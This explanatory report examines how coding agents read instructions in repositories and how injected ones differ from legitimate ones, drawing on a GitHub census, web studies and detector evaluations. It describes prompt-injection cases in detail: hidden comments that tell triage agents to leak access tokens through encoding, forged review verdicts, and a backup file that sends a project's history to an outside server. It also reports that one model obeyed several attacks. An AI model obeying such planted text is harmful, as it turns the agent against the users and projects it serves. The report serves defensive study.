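# Telling legitimate developer instructions from injected ones in code that agents read

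## How a coding agent comes to read instructions in a repository

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so it can do software work from a request in ordinary English. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Most of what these agents read comes from repositories, the shared folders where developers keep a project's code, documentation and settings, along with a history of every change. Many repositories are public, on the hosting site GitHub.

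Repositories are full of instructions, such as "install this version first," "don't edit that file by hand," and "run the formatter before you commit." Developers wrote most of these for other developers, but agents now read them too and can act on them, and an attacker can write the same kind of instruction. An agent would be nearly useless if it ignored every instruction it found in a file, because doing things the project's way is a large part of the job. But obeying all of them would let anyone who can get text in front of the agent direct what it does.

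### One session, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle in Codex. The agent assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either an answer or a tool call, a request to do something such as list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the agent runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back. This repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool call. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so everything the model has read stays in its input, at least until the conversation grows too long and the agent replaces it with a summary.

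Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows one Claude Code session and gives representative sizes in tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that the model handles as a single number). Before the user types anything, the session loads the system prompt, which holds Anthropic's own instructions to the model and takes 4,200 tokens. Notes from earlier sessions, a description of the machine, lists of available tools and skills, and the user's personal preferences add another 1,850. The project's CLAUDE.md loads next and takes 1,800. CLAUDE.md is an instruction file, which developers write for agents and the agent loads automatically. Other agents look for AGENTS.md or .cursorrules, and Anthropic now lets AGENTS.md load in place of CLAUDE.md.

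That makes about 7,850 tokens. The user's request, to fix a login bug, is 45.

The agent then opens four source files (6,900 tokens in total), and two more rule files load automatically because they apply to files it has opened. It searches the code for a name, edits two files and runs the tests. The search results and test report add another 1,800 tokens. Everything a tool returns, including the contents of a file, is called tool output. The files, search and tests alone produce 8,700 tokens of it in this session, nearly 200 times the length of the request. The user sees little of this, because the terminal shows a line such as "Read auth.ts" while the text of the file goes only to the model.

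The user's prompt is also a small part of what other agents send to the model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In the latest release of every agent, the user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request. Their test prompt was only 21 characters long, so a real one would take up a larger share. But they also ran each agent in an empty folder, so the requests lacked the project files that a real one could include.

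### Everything becomes one sequence

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, every message has a header that names a role. Software converts both headers and contents into one list of numbers, with reserved markers where each message starts and ends. When messages conflict, the roles rank from highest authority to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool.

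The label on a tool message names the tool but not the author of the text it returns. In Bolin's example, the model asks to see a project's README, the introductory document at the top of most repositories, and receives an identifier for the call and the text of the file. No field records who wrote a given line, when they wrote it, or whether anyone in charge of the project approved it.

The other labels are not much better evidence of who wrote a message. Anthropic delivers CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, although the user's colleague or the project's previous owner may have written it. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in user messages, and sometimes label a ready-made reply as the assistant's even though the model didn't produce it.

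A model may not keep to the role labels it gets. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role a model assigned to each token. The training data consisted of identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. Yet on realistic conversations, text that sounded like a user registered as the user's even inside the markers for tool output. Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The experiments used models from 2025, such as the GPT-5 family, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

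ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". A label on a piece of text can make one continuation more likely than another, but it can't prove who sent the text.

### Where repositories give orders

The instructions in a repository are ordinary. A README lists setup steps, often as commands to copy. A developer leaves a comment above a function warning others not to change the order of two calls. A Makefile is a set of named commands, so typing "make test" runs whatever its author put under that name. Package manifests and other configuration files serve a similar purpose. A contribution guide explains how to format a change before submitting it. Instruction files are the most direct. For example, Anthropic suggests the line "Run npm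 test before committing" for CLAUDE.md. That file can also import a README, which loads text written for human visitors at the start of the session as guidance for the agent.

Programs write "auto-generated, do not edit" notices at the top of files that they will later overwrite. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI systems, and such notices were common among the READMEs that their classifier flagged by mistake. Hidden text is present in the raw file but absent from the page a person views. It is usually in an HTML comment, which also has legitimate uses. Maintainers, the people who run a project and decide which changes go in, put guidance in hidden comments inside the templates for bug reports and proposed changes. GitHub copies the template into each new post, so the hidden guidance becomes part of text that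 appears under the name of whoever filled in the form.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, catalogue the places where attackers put their instructions: rule files, code comments, issues, pull requests, READMEs, package manifests. It is very nearly the same list. (An issue is a bug report or request posted on the project's page, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code.)

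### One sentence, four authors

Take the sentence "run this script before the tests", and suppose that an agent comes across it in four places.

| Where the sentence is | Who wrote it | What reaches the model with it | Where the agent could learn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The README | A maintainer | The path of the file | The repository's history, which records who committed each line |
| An issue | A stranger | The issue's title and number, perhaps an account name | GitHub's record of the account's relation to the project |
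| A comment in a test file | An outside contributor | The path of the file | The history, and any review of the contributor's change |
| A downloaded dependency | Someone unknown | A path containing the package's name | The site that distributes the package |

A dependency is a package written by someone else that the project needs to run. An agent may well open one while tracing an error, and the project's own history usually doesn't show who wrote the dependency's contents. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Takedown* that an attacker who controls a module included in an honest project can therefore place hostile text where an agent working on that project might read it.

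Provenance is better evidence for telling the four apart than wording or path. It covers who wrote the text, the author's role in the project, and how the text got into the repository. The wording is identical in all four. The path helps a little, because it separates the project's own files from downloaded ones, but a maintainer and a first-time contributor can both write in the same test file. Most of the provenance information exists somewhere, but it isn't included with the text, so the agent or the software around it has to look it up.

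The agent could also read the script. A script that creates an empty test database is fine and one that uploads the user's passwords is not, regardless of who recommended it. What the script does is probably the most relevant evidence, though scripts can be long, and some download more code when they run.

Whether an instruction is legitimate also depends on what the user asked for. If the user asked the agent to "reproduce the bug in this issue", the stranger's sentence may be exactly the step the user wants followed. And if somebody has stolen the maintainer's password, the README may contain the attack. The table therefore doesn't necessarily show one good instruction followed by three bad ones.

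### Who writes, and whose agent reads

Nakibly and Babo classify the places where text appears by who writes there and whose agents read it. Maintainers write a README, and the agents that read it mostly belong to visitors, such as a developer who has told an assistant to add the library to a product. An attack in a README therefore affects the visitor, and it requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users or someone who has gained a maintainer's access. Anyone with an account can write an issue, and the maintainers' own agents read it when they sort incoming reports, review code or run automated checks. Those agents often hold credentials that can change the repository, so an outsider who lacks that access can try to use it by writing instructions to the agent. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy.

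The other two places in the example fit the same scheme. The maintainers' review agent reads a contributor's test file first, and if the maintainers accept the change, the agents of everyone who works on the code read it too. When a project uses a dependency, its agents read text by developers who may never have heard of the project.

The same words can therefore be harmless or hostile. A project that tells its own sorting agent to skip an issue is configuring its software, while an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking it. Nakibly and Babo define an attack by who stands to be harmed. They count a text as an attack if it tries to turn somebody else's agent against the person or project that agent serves, so the writer's identity alone does not determine whether a text is an attack. Their definition excludes an owner who plants a hostile instruction in a repository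 to test their own agent.

A legitimate instruction is text in a repository that asks its reader to do something in line with the interests of the person the agent works for. An injected instruction is text that someone places where an agent will read it, to make the agent act against that person's interests. The text's style, where it is hidden and its author's job title don't matter to either definition. An out-of-date setup step that breaks the user's machine is not an injection, because nobody put it there to do harm. Some requests don't fit clearly into either category, such as a project's demand that contributors' agents identify themselves as AI. That rule primarily serves the project, though a contributor who wants the change accepted has good reason to comply.

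The drawback of this definition is that interests can't be read directly from the text, so anyone sorting instructions has to rely on a visible proxy for them.

### Where the idea came from

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) discussed examples from Riley Goodside, who had asked a model to translate a sentence and got it to obey the sentence instead. Willison attributed the problem to programmers building prompts by joining their own trusted instructions to untrusted input. He compared this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, and he hoped for a similar fix for language models. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely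 difficult, if not impossible, with the current model designs.

In those first examples, the hostile text came from the user's own input, which is direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks in which the user is the victim. An attacker can leave instructions in a web page, an email or a document for somebody else's model to retrieve. They named this indirect prompt injection. Their list of places an attacker could leave instructions already included code imported from repositories, at a time when the typical coding tool only suggested the next few lines.

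Writers still differ slightly in how they use the terms "direct" and "indirect" injection. Lee and colleagues class a poisoned instruction file as direct injection because agents insert its text straight into their requests to the model. The same file counts as indirect injection if the term means text that reaches the model through content it reads rather than from its user. This second definition keeps the focus on who is harmed.

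The comparison with databases has held up less well. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says the usual defences try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC would prefer engineers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which shifts effort from building a perfect filter to limiting the damage a confused agent can do.

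### Measuring the mistakes

Any method of telling legitimate instructions from injected ones will make some mistakes. The simplest method is a detector, which is a rule, classifier or model that labels a text as injected or harmless before the agent acts on it. Four measures help to judge a detector's performance. The true-positive rate is the share of injected texts that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The base rate is the share of all examined texts that are injected, which depends on where the detector is used, not on how good it is. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are injected.

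People often confuse the second of these with the last. A false-positive rate of 1% means that one in a hundred harmless texts sets off the alarm, not that one in a hundred alarms is false. If injected text is rare, most alarms can be false even at that rate, because there is so much more harmless text to flag by mistake.

A coding agent that mistakes legitimate instructions for injected ones can fail at its task. If it rejects a setup step, it can't run the tests. If it dismisses a "do not edit" notice, it makes its fix in a file that the next build will overwrite, and may report that the job is done.

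### Five views

Researchers and vendors have proposed five ways for an agent to decide which instructions to follow, and many products combine several of them.

- Injected text gives itself away by its wording or by what it asks for, so a detector can catch it before the agent acts.
- Trust should follow the author, so the agent should find out who wrote an instruction and what standing that person has in the project.
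- Developers should train models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources, so that the user's request outweighs anything that arrives as tool output.
- Instructions for agents belong in designated files, and the agent should treat the rest of the repository as information.
- Whatever the agent reads, its operators should limit what it is able to do, so that obeying the wrong sentence causes little damage.

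## What AI-directed text in repositories is for, and how often it is an attack

Whether an agent should distrust hidden messages depends partly on who usually writes them, since an agent that ignores them all loses little only if nearly all come from attackers. In a census published in November 2026, Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments and identified 2,281 that contained hidden text meant for AI agents. Only 43 were attacks. In two thirds of the 2,281, a project was addressing its own agents.

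### From 142.7 million posts to 2,281 findings

Most of the data came from a crawl of every public issue and pull request opened on GitHub between June 1 and September 30, 2026, about 95.1 million. The crawl didn't include comments, so Nakibly and Babo added roughly 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, some dating back to August 2025. They also downloaded the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars.

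They first searched for typical attack phrases but mostly found people discussing prompt injection, so they looked for hidden text instead. A program extracted the HTML comments from each post, excluding the standard markers that GitHub apps add. About 4.9 million posts, 3.4% of the total, still contained hidden text. Most of it was mundane: reminders to people filling in forms, passages that someone had disabled but not deleted, and bookkeeping by other software.

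A fast language model then flagged 34,448 posts as possible injections, and a stronger model kept 13,141 of them. In 7,890 of those, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own template. Nakibly and Babo reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand, reading each full post and, where it mattered, the code that would process it.

The review removed more than half of the candidates. It excluded 1,901 that were either false positives or owners testing their own agents, and 1,028 markers that only conventional software reads or for which no reader could be found. It also excluded 30 attacks on ordinary automation with no AI in it, and 11 security tests that were recognisable as tests and couldn't do harm. A test that sent data to an outside collection service still counted as an attack, because a thief could use the same services that researchers favour.

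### Four uses

| Category | Findings | Share | New in June 2026 | New in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration | 1,519 | 67% | 35 | 297 |
| Content override | 374 | 16% | 40 | 74 |
| Defensive text | 345 | 15% | 43 | 77 |
| Attack | 43 | 2% | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 2,281 | 100% | 133 | 452 |

(The monthly columns cover only the crawl, so they leave out comments.)

First-party orchestration means a project's own markers or instructions, addressed to its own agents. The aidevops project, for example, runs several AI workers that choose tasks from the same list of issues. To avoid duplicating work, a worker posts a hidden comment containing its name, the time and a random number. It then waits eight seconds, rereads the thread, and starts the task if its claim came first. Such agent-to-agent messages make up 71% of the category. In most of the rest, a maintainer or a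 template instructs the project's AI directly.

Content override is text that steers what somebody's AI writes. About 11% of these findings are simply instructions for an AI reviewer to write its review in Japanese, and all but one of those are addressed to Copilot, GitHub's own assistant. Some teams put settings for the AI in hidden comments, either because there is no configuration file or because they want the setting to apply to only one pull request.

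Maintainers use defensive text to restrict agents, ask them to identify themselves, or trap them. OpenHands, which develops open-source coding agents, reserves part of its pull request form for a person to vouch for the testing. A hidden line in the form reads "AI/LLM agents: Do not edit the HUMAN section." Traps make up only 4% of the defensive findings in the crawl. One project asks automated agents to add three robot emojis to the title of their pull request, which lets the maintainers identify them.

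One attack was an issue filed in July 2026 against agent-framework, a Microsoft project. It looked like an ordinary bug report but contained hidden text, in which the attacker posed as an insider leaving a note for the triage agent. This agent is an AI that sorts new issues and is meant to stop posts like this one. The attacker claimed that the issue had already passed review and ordered the agent to output the exact values that the project's gate checks for. An agent that obeyed would have let the issue through.

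### How often is it an attack?

The 43 attacks come to about one in 3.3 million posts, but the rate depends heavily on which texts are counted. Attacks make up about one in 114,000 posts with any hidden text and one in 53 hidden texts that address an AI.

The rate of attacks also varies by project. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and four of the attacks on Google's gemini-cli fall between numbers 21,573 and 28,901. That is roughly one attack per 1,800 issues and pull requests. This overstates the rate because the range begins and ends with an attack, but an average over all of GitHub is still little reassurance to the maintainers of a prominent AI project.

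A few heavy users also distort the shares. The five most active repositories account for 39% of the findings, and two families, aidevops and a project called Chained, account for 54% of the orchestration markers. Counting repositories instead of posts makes the shares more even. Of the 435 repositories with AI-directed hidden text, 178 contain orchestration, 156 content override, 96 defensive text and 32 attacks. Attacks appear in 7% of these repositories, compared with 2% of posts.

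The legitimate uses are growing quickly. Between June and September, findings rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, while the monthly number of new issues and pull requests rose by 55%. Most of the increase in the rate came from orchestration, which rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million as the number of projects using it grew from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no clear trend. Eleven of the 15 in June came from one account on one day, and there were four in September, less than 1% of that month's findings.

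Text for agents was also rare in READMEs, but more common than in issues, pull requests and comments. Nakibly and Babo found it in 107 of the two million READMEs they checked, or more than 50 per million, compared with 16 per million posts. Content override appeared in 80 of them, defensive text in 23 and attacks in four. The four attacks are two distinct texts, each found in a repository and in a renamed copy of it. In one, the project's lead developer encoded an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and buy a digital token. In the other, a hidden comment directs any coding agent to run a long download and training procedure without asking its user for confirmation.

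Nakibly and Babo also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created during one week in October 2026 and found no attacks. They take this as support for their view that text written by maintainers rarely carries attacks. Such attacks do look rare in absolute terms, but four in two million is two per million, compared with 0.3 per million for issues, pull requests and comments. The higher figure rests on only two distinct texts, so the difference could easily be chance, but it isn't evidence that READMEs are safer.

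### How alike they sound

Several of the attacks have a harmless near-twin elsewhere in the census.

| What the author wants | A harmless case | An attack |
|---|---|---|
| Action without confirmation | A project's workflow orders its own AI reviewer to correct a title immediately, with no further questions | A README directs visitors' agents to run every step without asking their users |
| Something kept from human reviewers | A contributor to pandas-stubs leaves an agent a plan marked "invisible to human reviewers" | A user requests a feature for a game bot and wants one part of it kept secret during review |
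| Particular words in the agent's output | A ClickHouse maintainer asks the project's AI reviewer to include a certain word in its report | An outsider asks a Google project's triage agent to post that a bot has verified the change |
| A condition for contributing | The project fleet asks agents to state which tool and model they are | An account requires agents to star all its repositories and follow it before they fix a bug |
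| A record of approval | A project's agents mark a change as ready to merge | An outsider claims that an issue has already passed review |

Tone does little to distinguish the two columns. The workflow's harmless instruction about the title is marked "MUST EXECUTE" in capitals, whereas the person who asked for a secret feature explained that "it's a surprise." That feature gave the requester a million points whenever anyone used the new command. Secrecy and appeals to authority aren't decisive either, since projects do have internal notes and approvals. The columns differ mostly in whose agent the author is addressing and who gains if it complies.

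Orchestration markers appear in public threads, so an outsider could post one. Nakibly and Babo counted 47 markers in 10 projects that record an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attack that copied a marker a project actually uses, and they didn't examine whether the software reading the markers verifies who wrote them.

Some of the labels are debatable. The project screenpipe asks AI agents to put its promotional header on every source file they create, "even outside screenpipe repo". Nakibly and Babo class that as content override, but a developer who finds someone else's advertisement throughout an unrelated product might well call it an injection. They give the same label to a README that uses invisible characters to ask AI models to praise every commit by a particular contributor and keep the request confidential. Conversely, someone who asked an agent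 to reproduce a training run might be happy for it to follow the README's steps without stopping.

Self-promotion accounts for about 6% of content override, or about 22 findings. Even if all of them were attacks, attacks would still make up under 3% of the total.

### What the attackers wanted

Nineteen of the 43 attacks were attempts to steal secrets. The most elaborate was in a bug report to gemini-cli about keys that contain special characters. In a hidden comment, the attacker addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by its function, invented a maintenance mode, and asked it to run a command using its real shell tool. The command would have encoded the workflow's access token so that GitHub's secret masking wouldn't catch it, and copied it into a variable with an innocent-looking name. Any later step that printed the variable would have leaked the token.

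Another sixteen tried to get the agent to do something unrelated to its task. One was the secret points award, and eleven were the demands for stars and follows that a single account posted in eleven of its own repositories. The remaining eight tried to forge a verdict, as in the note to Microsoft's triage agent. In three issues on an Azure project, one user wrote fake triage instructions to change the labels on somebody else's pull request and hide the change.

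The attackers seem to have chosen their targets. In 24 cases they addressed a specific agent that the project runs: an issue-sorting agent in 17, an agent running automated checks in five, and a code reviewer in two. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's workflow definition. Excluding the eleven bait issues, 59% of the attacks sought secrets and 59% targeted those six companies.

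Some of the attackers were probably security researchers. Several of the targets pay rewards for reported flaws, and six attacks sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that an exploit ran. The accounts also weren't disposable, as those that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack. It is therefore hard to say how many of the 43 were crimes, but a maintainer whose token is sent to a stranger's server has to replace it whatever the sender's motive.

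When Nakibly and Babo checked again on November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, one had been edited and eight were gone. The bait account had removed seven of those eight, along with the repositories, so only one targeted project had deleted an attack. Two attacks in OpenAI's codex repository had been there for seven months. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text. A triage agent may read an issue only when it arrives, but a coding agent looking for background on a bug could open it much later.

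Legitimate hidden text also lasts. On the same date, 90% of the content overrides, 95% of the defensive texts and 98% of a sample of 200 orchestration markers were still intact.

### What the census leaves out

Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text. Their figures exclude instructions that an attacker writes in the visible part of an issue or puts in source code, commit messages or instruction files such as AGENTS.md. This is a large omission for a coding agent working on a developer's machine. The census covers none of the project files or tool output in Anthropic's login-bug session, for example. Its figures apply best to agents that read incoming issues and pull requests.

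Coverage of comments is also thin. GH Archive was the only source of comments, and by August 2026 it held only about 2% of the volume of issues that the crawl recorded. Even so, nearly half of the orchestration findings are in comments, which suggests that the true amount is far larger. Finding no attacks in comments is weaker evidence than it would be in a complete crawl. Manual review could correct the models' false alarms but couldn't recover anything they missed, so 43 is a minimum.

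### The open web, and one file on 531 sites

Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 findings per million posts with roughly 13 per million pages on the open web. The web figure comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, in which Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and then validated the matches. They confirmed 15,387 instances across the 1.2 billion web addresses they examined, or about 13 per million.

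But 3,312 of the instances came from two other search services that weren't part of the 1.2 billion addresses. Common Crawl, the public archive that supplied those addresses, held 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about 10 instances and 8 affected pages per million addresses. The methods also differ. The GitHub census counts hidden text with any wording, while the web study counts set phrases whether hidden or visible, so the closeness of the two rates probably means very little.

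Purpose is a better basis for comparing the two collections. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues found that the largest group, 8,894 instances, was meant to disrupt the AI reading the page, usually by making it produce garbage. Another 4,093 were meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract data. The GitHub census, about a seventh the size, has 19 attempts to steal secrets. This difference fits what the agents can access. A program that summarises web pages may hold nothing valuable, while an agent inside a project's automation often has a token that allows changes to the code.

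Google also scanned Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion or attempts to keep agents away. The few aimed at theft or destruction looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no overall rate. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more serious attempt on the web, a scam advertisement with hidden instructions meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of that attack working on a deployed system.

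A newer case targets coding agents directly. Abbi Labs' *Breakdown*, a security vendor's account of a Unit 42 report published on December 5, 2026, describes 531 websites that serve the same file at an address where agents often look for a plain-text version of a page. The file is written as guidance on "Continuous Project Backups". It directs the agent to connect the user's project to an outside server and send every branch and tag there, at the start of each work session and at several later points. An agent that complied would hand over the project's entire committed history.

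Fewer than 531 attackers are probably behind those 531 sites. Of the 523 with a recorded server address, 521 are in two neighbouring ranges belonging to one hosting provider, which suggests a single operator or shared software. The backup server's domain was about a month old when Unit 42 noticed the file. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent has followed the instructions.

Neither count would have included the file. Its text is visible, so a search for concealed text would miss it even if somebody pasted it into an issue, and it doesn't use the usual language about ignoring earlier instructions. Abbi Labs points out that it also includes sensible precautions, telling the agent never to commit secrets, never to force-push, and to ask the user before changing an existing connection. A careful engineer could have written the same precautions for a real backup service.

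## The view that injected text can be recognised by its content

On this view, injected text differs from legitimate text in its wording, in how its author hid it, or in the action requested, so a detector can catch it before the agent acts. The backup file on those 531 websites has no telltale phrase, but it contains an instruction for the agent to copy a project's entire history to a server the user never mentioned. Anyone who knew the user had only asked for a bug fix could spot the mismatch.

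The practical case for screening is strong. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, points out that a detector "needs no change to the agent or the model". Developers put it between the tools and the model, where it checks each tool output. The repository doesn't need to change either, which helps because most maintainers don't know which agents will read their files.

Screening can also take very little compute. The program Nakibly and Babo used to find hidden text processed about 4,300 posts per second on one laptop-class machine, without calling a language model.

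Perhaps the best argument for a detector is that it needs only the text, so it works even when the origin is unknown. Downloaded dependencies, web pages and error messages may arrive with no usable record of who wrote them, and a method based on authorship is little help there. A detector might also catch an attack posted from a maintainer's stolen account, where the record of authorship would be misleading.

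Developers still have to decide what happens to flagged text. According to Liu, they usually either drop the tool output or stop the task and ask a person. Anthropic takes a milder approach in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets most actions run without the user's approval. Anthropic explains that a detector scans file contents, web pages and command output. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and go by what the user asked for. After a false alarm, the agent still has the text, along with an unnecessary warning.

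### Phrases and commands

The simplest detector compares a text with a list of patterns and returns any matches. Nakibly and Babo built such a list to compare with their own method. They started from recurring attack formulas, such as telling a model to discard its instructions or adopt a new role, and varied the verbs, targets and identities until they had 3,721 phrases. They ran the list on a month of GitHub posts. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and anything by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms.

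A phrase list can't distinguish someone using a phrase from someone quoting it in a security report or testing a filter with it. It also misses attacks that use different words or another language.

Patterns can instead describe dangerous actions. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses 530 patterns, many of them for suspicious commands, including those that decode a disguised command and run it, read the file that holds cloud credentials, upload local files, or add lines to the script that runs whenever a terminal opens. These patterns match however politely the request is worded. Legitimate installers sometimes edit that startup script too, though, so a match identifies an action worth checking but doesn't establish whether the user would object to it.

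### Text that people can't see

A concealment scanner takes the raw text of a page, works out which parts the site won't display, and returns those parts. Nakibly and Babo looked for four techniques:

- HTML comments, which GitHub never displays.
- Invisible Unicode characters, some of which can spell out a whole English message.
- Mathematical notation coloured white to match the page.
- Styling (CSS) that hides an element or shrinks its text to nothing.

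The same text can be hidden in one viewer and visible in another. GitHub removes inline styling, so the fourth technique fails there, but package registries and editor previews may apply that styling to the same README. The scanner ignores code blocks because GitHub shows their text exactly as written.

Concealment is an appealing signal because, as Nakibly and Babo put it, it "does not depend on wording or language". One attacker in their census filed the same request twice and disguised the characters the second time, apparently to get past filters. The lead developer who hid an order to buy a digital token encoded it in hexadecimal digits. A phrase list would have to cover each disguise, but all three texts were in HTML comments, so the scanner could find them without decoding anything. When an author hides text from people but leaves it for agents, the two get different versions of the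 page, and a program can check for that difference without guessing at the author's motives.

GitHub's website applies this idea by displaying a notice on any file that contains hidden Unicode text (GitHub, 2025). The notice advises readers to open the file in an editor that shows the characters and check that they need to be there.

Nakibly and Babo found invisible Unicode characters in 1,777 of two million READMEs and decoded every instance by hand. Almost all were legitimate, such as those that control how emoji appear or that Persian and Arabic spelling requires. Only one README used them to instruct agents. Of the 107 READMEs with hidden text for agents, 105 used HTML comments, so a warning about Unicode covers a technique that is rarely used in practice, though it is popular in demonstrations.

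HTML comments are also weak evidence of hostility, since only one in 53 of the hidden texts addressed to AI in issues, pull requests and comments was an attack. A concealment scanner is therefore more useful for choosing what to inspect than for deciding what to reject. It also finds little in source code, where ordinary comments are visible to anyone who opens the file, even if the user never does.

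### Removing hidden text

Some platforms delete hidden text without inspecting its content. GitHub does this for Copilot cloud agent, which works on issues that developers assign to it. According to the documentation, GitHub filters hidden characters out of user input and doesn't pass the agent text entered as an HTML comment in an issue or pull request comment. The documentation doesn't mention files in the repository, so a comment hidden in a README may still reach the agent.

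Claude Code also removes some HTML comments, but for a different reason. It strips them from CLAUDE.md when the file loads so that maintainers can leave each other notes without using up space in the model's input. The comments still appear if the agent later opens the file with its reading tool, so an instruction hidden in one could reach the model partway through a session.

Stripping comments worked against the attacks in the census. Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks to five models with simulated tools. One small model carried out eight of them in full or in part, but none once the comments were removed. The other four models obeyed none of the attacks, with or without the comments.

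Filtering out hidden text also removes legitimate hidden text. If two aidevops workers can't read each other's claims, both may start the same task. A contributor's agent may fill in the section reserved for humans if it never receives OpenHands' hidden line about that section. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author instead of by format.

### Small classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a written list. Two widely tested ones are Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard. Each is a small language model that gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the text if the score passes a threshold, normally 0.5. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has only 279 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The classifiers that Liu tested accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, so a long file has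 to be split, which could separate a command from the paragraph explaining it.

What a classifier flags depends on its training. Meta trained Prompt Guard on a large collection of known attacks to detect text that tries to override the system's or user's instructions. An extra setup step fits that description poorly compared with "ignore your previous instructions", because someone can follow the step and still do everything the user asked. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA, a test collection of emails, tables and programming questions with attacks inserted. Liu found that classifiers do best on inputs whose form resembles their training data, so good results on emails are weak evidence that a classifier will work on build logs.

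DataSentinel, another detector, tests whether a text can make a model follow its instructions. It puts its own instruction before the text, telling a specially trained model to output a secret key. The text passes if the model outputs the key. If the key is missing, something in the text has probably diverted the model, but a legitimate setup instruction might do that too.

### A judge that knows the task

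None of the detectors discussed so far uses the user's request. Liu also tested language models as judges, giving each one the request and a single tool output. Liu asked each model whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability the model gave to "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of its answer.

For the backup file, this is the right comparison, and a competent judge should see the mismatch however careful the file sounds.

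Users rarely spell out the intermediate steps. Someone who asks for a bug fix usually doesn't ask the agent to run the formatter, but the contribution guide includes that instruction, and the user would want it followed. A judge that applied Liu's question literally would treat the instruction as suspicious. It could instead decide whether the user would object, but then it would have to guess at preferences that the request doesn't mention. Liu notes that a judge's verdict depends on the question it is given, and that the original question covers some kinds of attack better than others.

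A judge also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can address the judge directly. When Nakibly and Babo used models to sort their candidates, they prepared for this by wrapping each hidden text in markers, removing any imitation markers from inside it, and telling the model to treat the contents as data and never follow them. They also told the model whether the writer was the repository's owner, a known tool, another bot or some other account, so it wasn't judging by content alone.

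### Scanners for skill files

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent how to do a kind of task. Users download skills from public registries, and the agent loads one when it seems relevant. SkillGate screens skills in four stages before they reach the agent, using both pattern matching and a judge.

1. A program intercepts the command that installs the skill and extracts the text. Users can also have it check skill content that arrives from outside tool servers.
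2. The 530 patterns run over the text. If nothing matches, SkillGate labels the file safe and allows it, without calling a language model.
3. If something matches, SkillGate cuts out the 500 characters on each side of the match. It sends up to 20 of these excerpts to a language model, along with the skill's name and path. The model labels them safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
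4. SkillGate blocks a malicious file if the confidence is at least 0.7. It quarantines a suspicious one for human review at 0.5 or above, and below that only warns the user.

This design saves a lot of money by sending less text to the judge model. In a test on 1,650 files, 67% never went to the judge, and SkillGate sent 77% fewer tokens than if it had submitted every file in full. Screening took 0.8 seconds on average. However, an attack that matches no pattern gets through without the judge examining it. Users can choose to send every file to the judge, but they then lose much of the saving. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know SkillGate is there and hasn't studied its rules.

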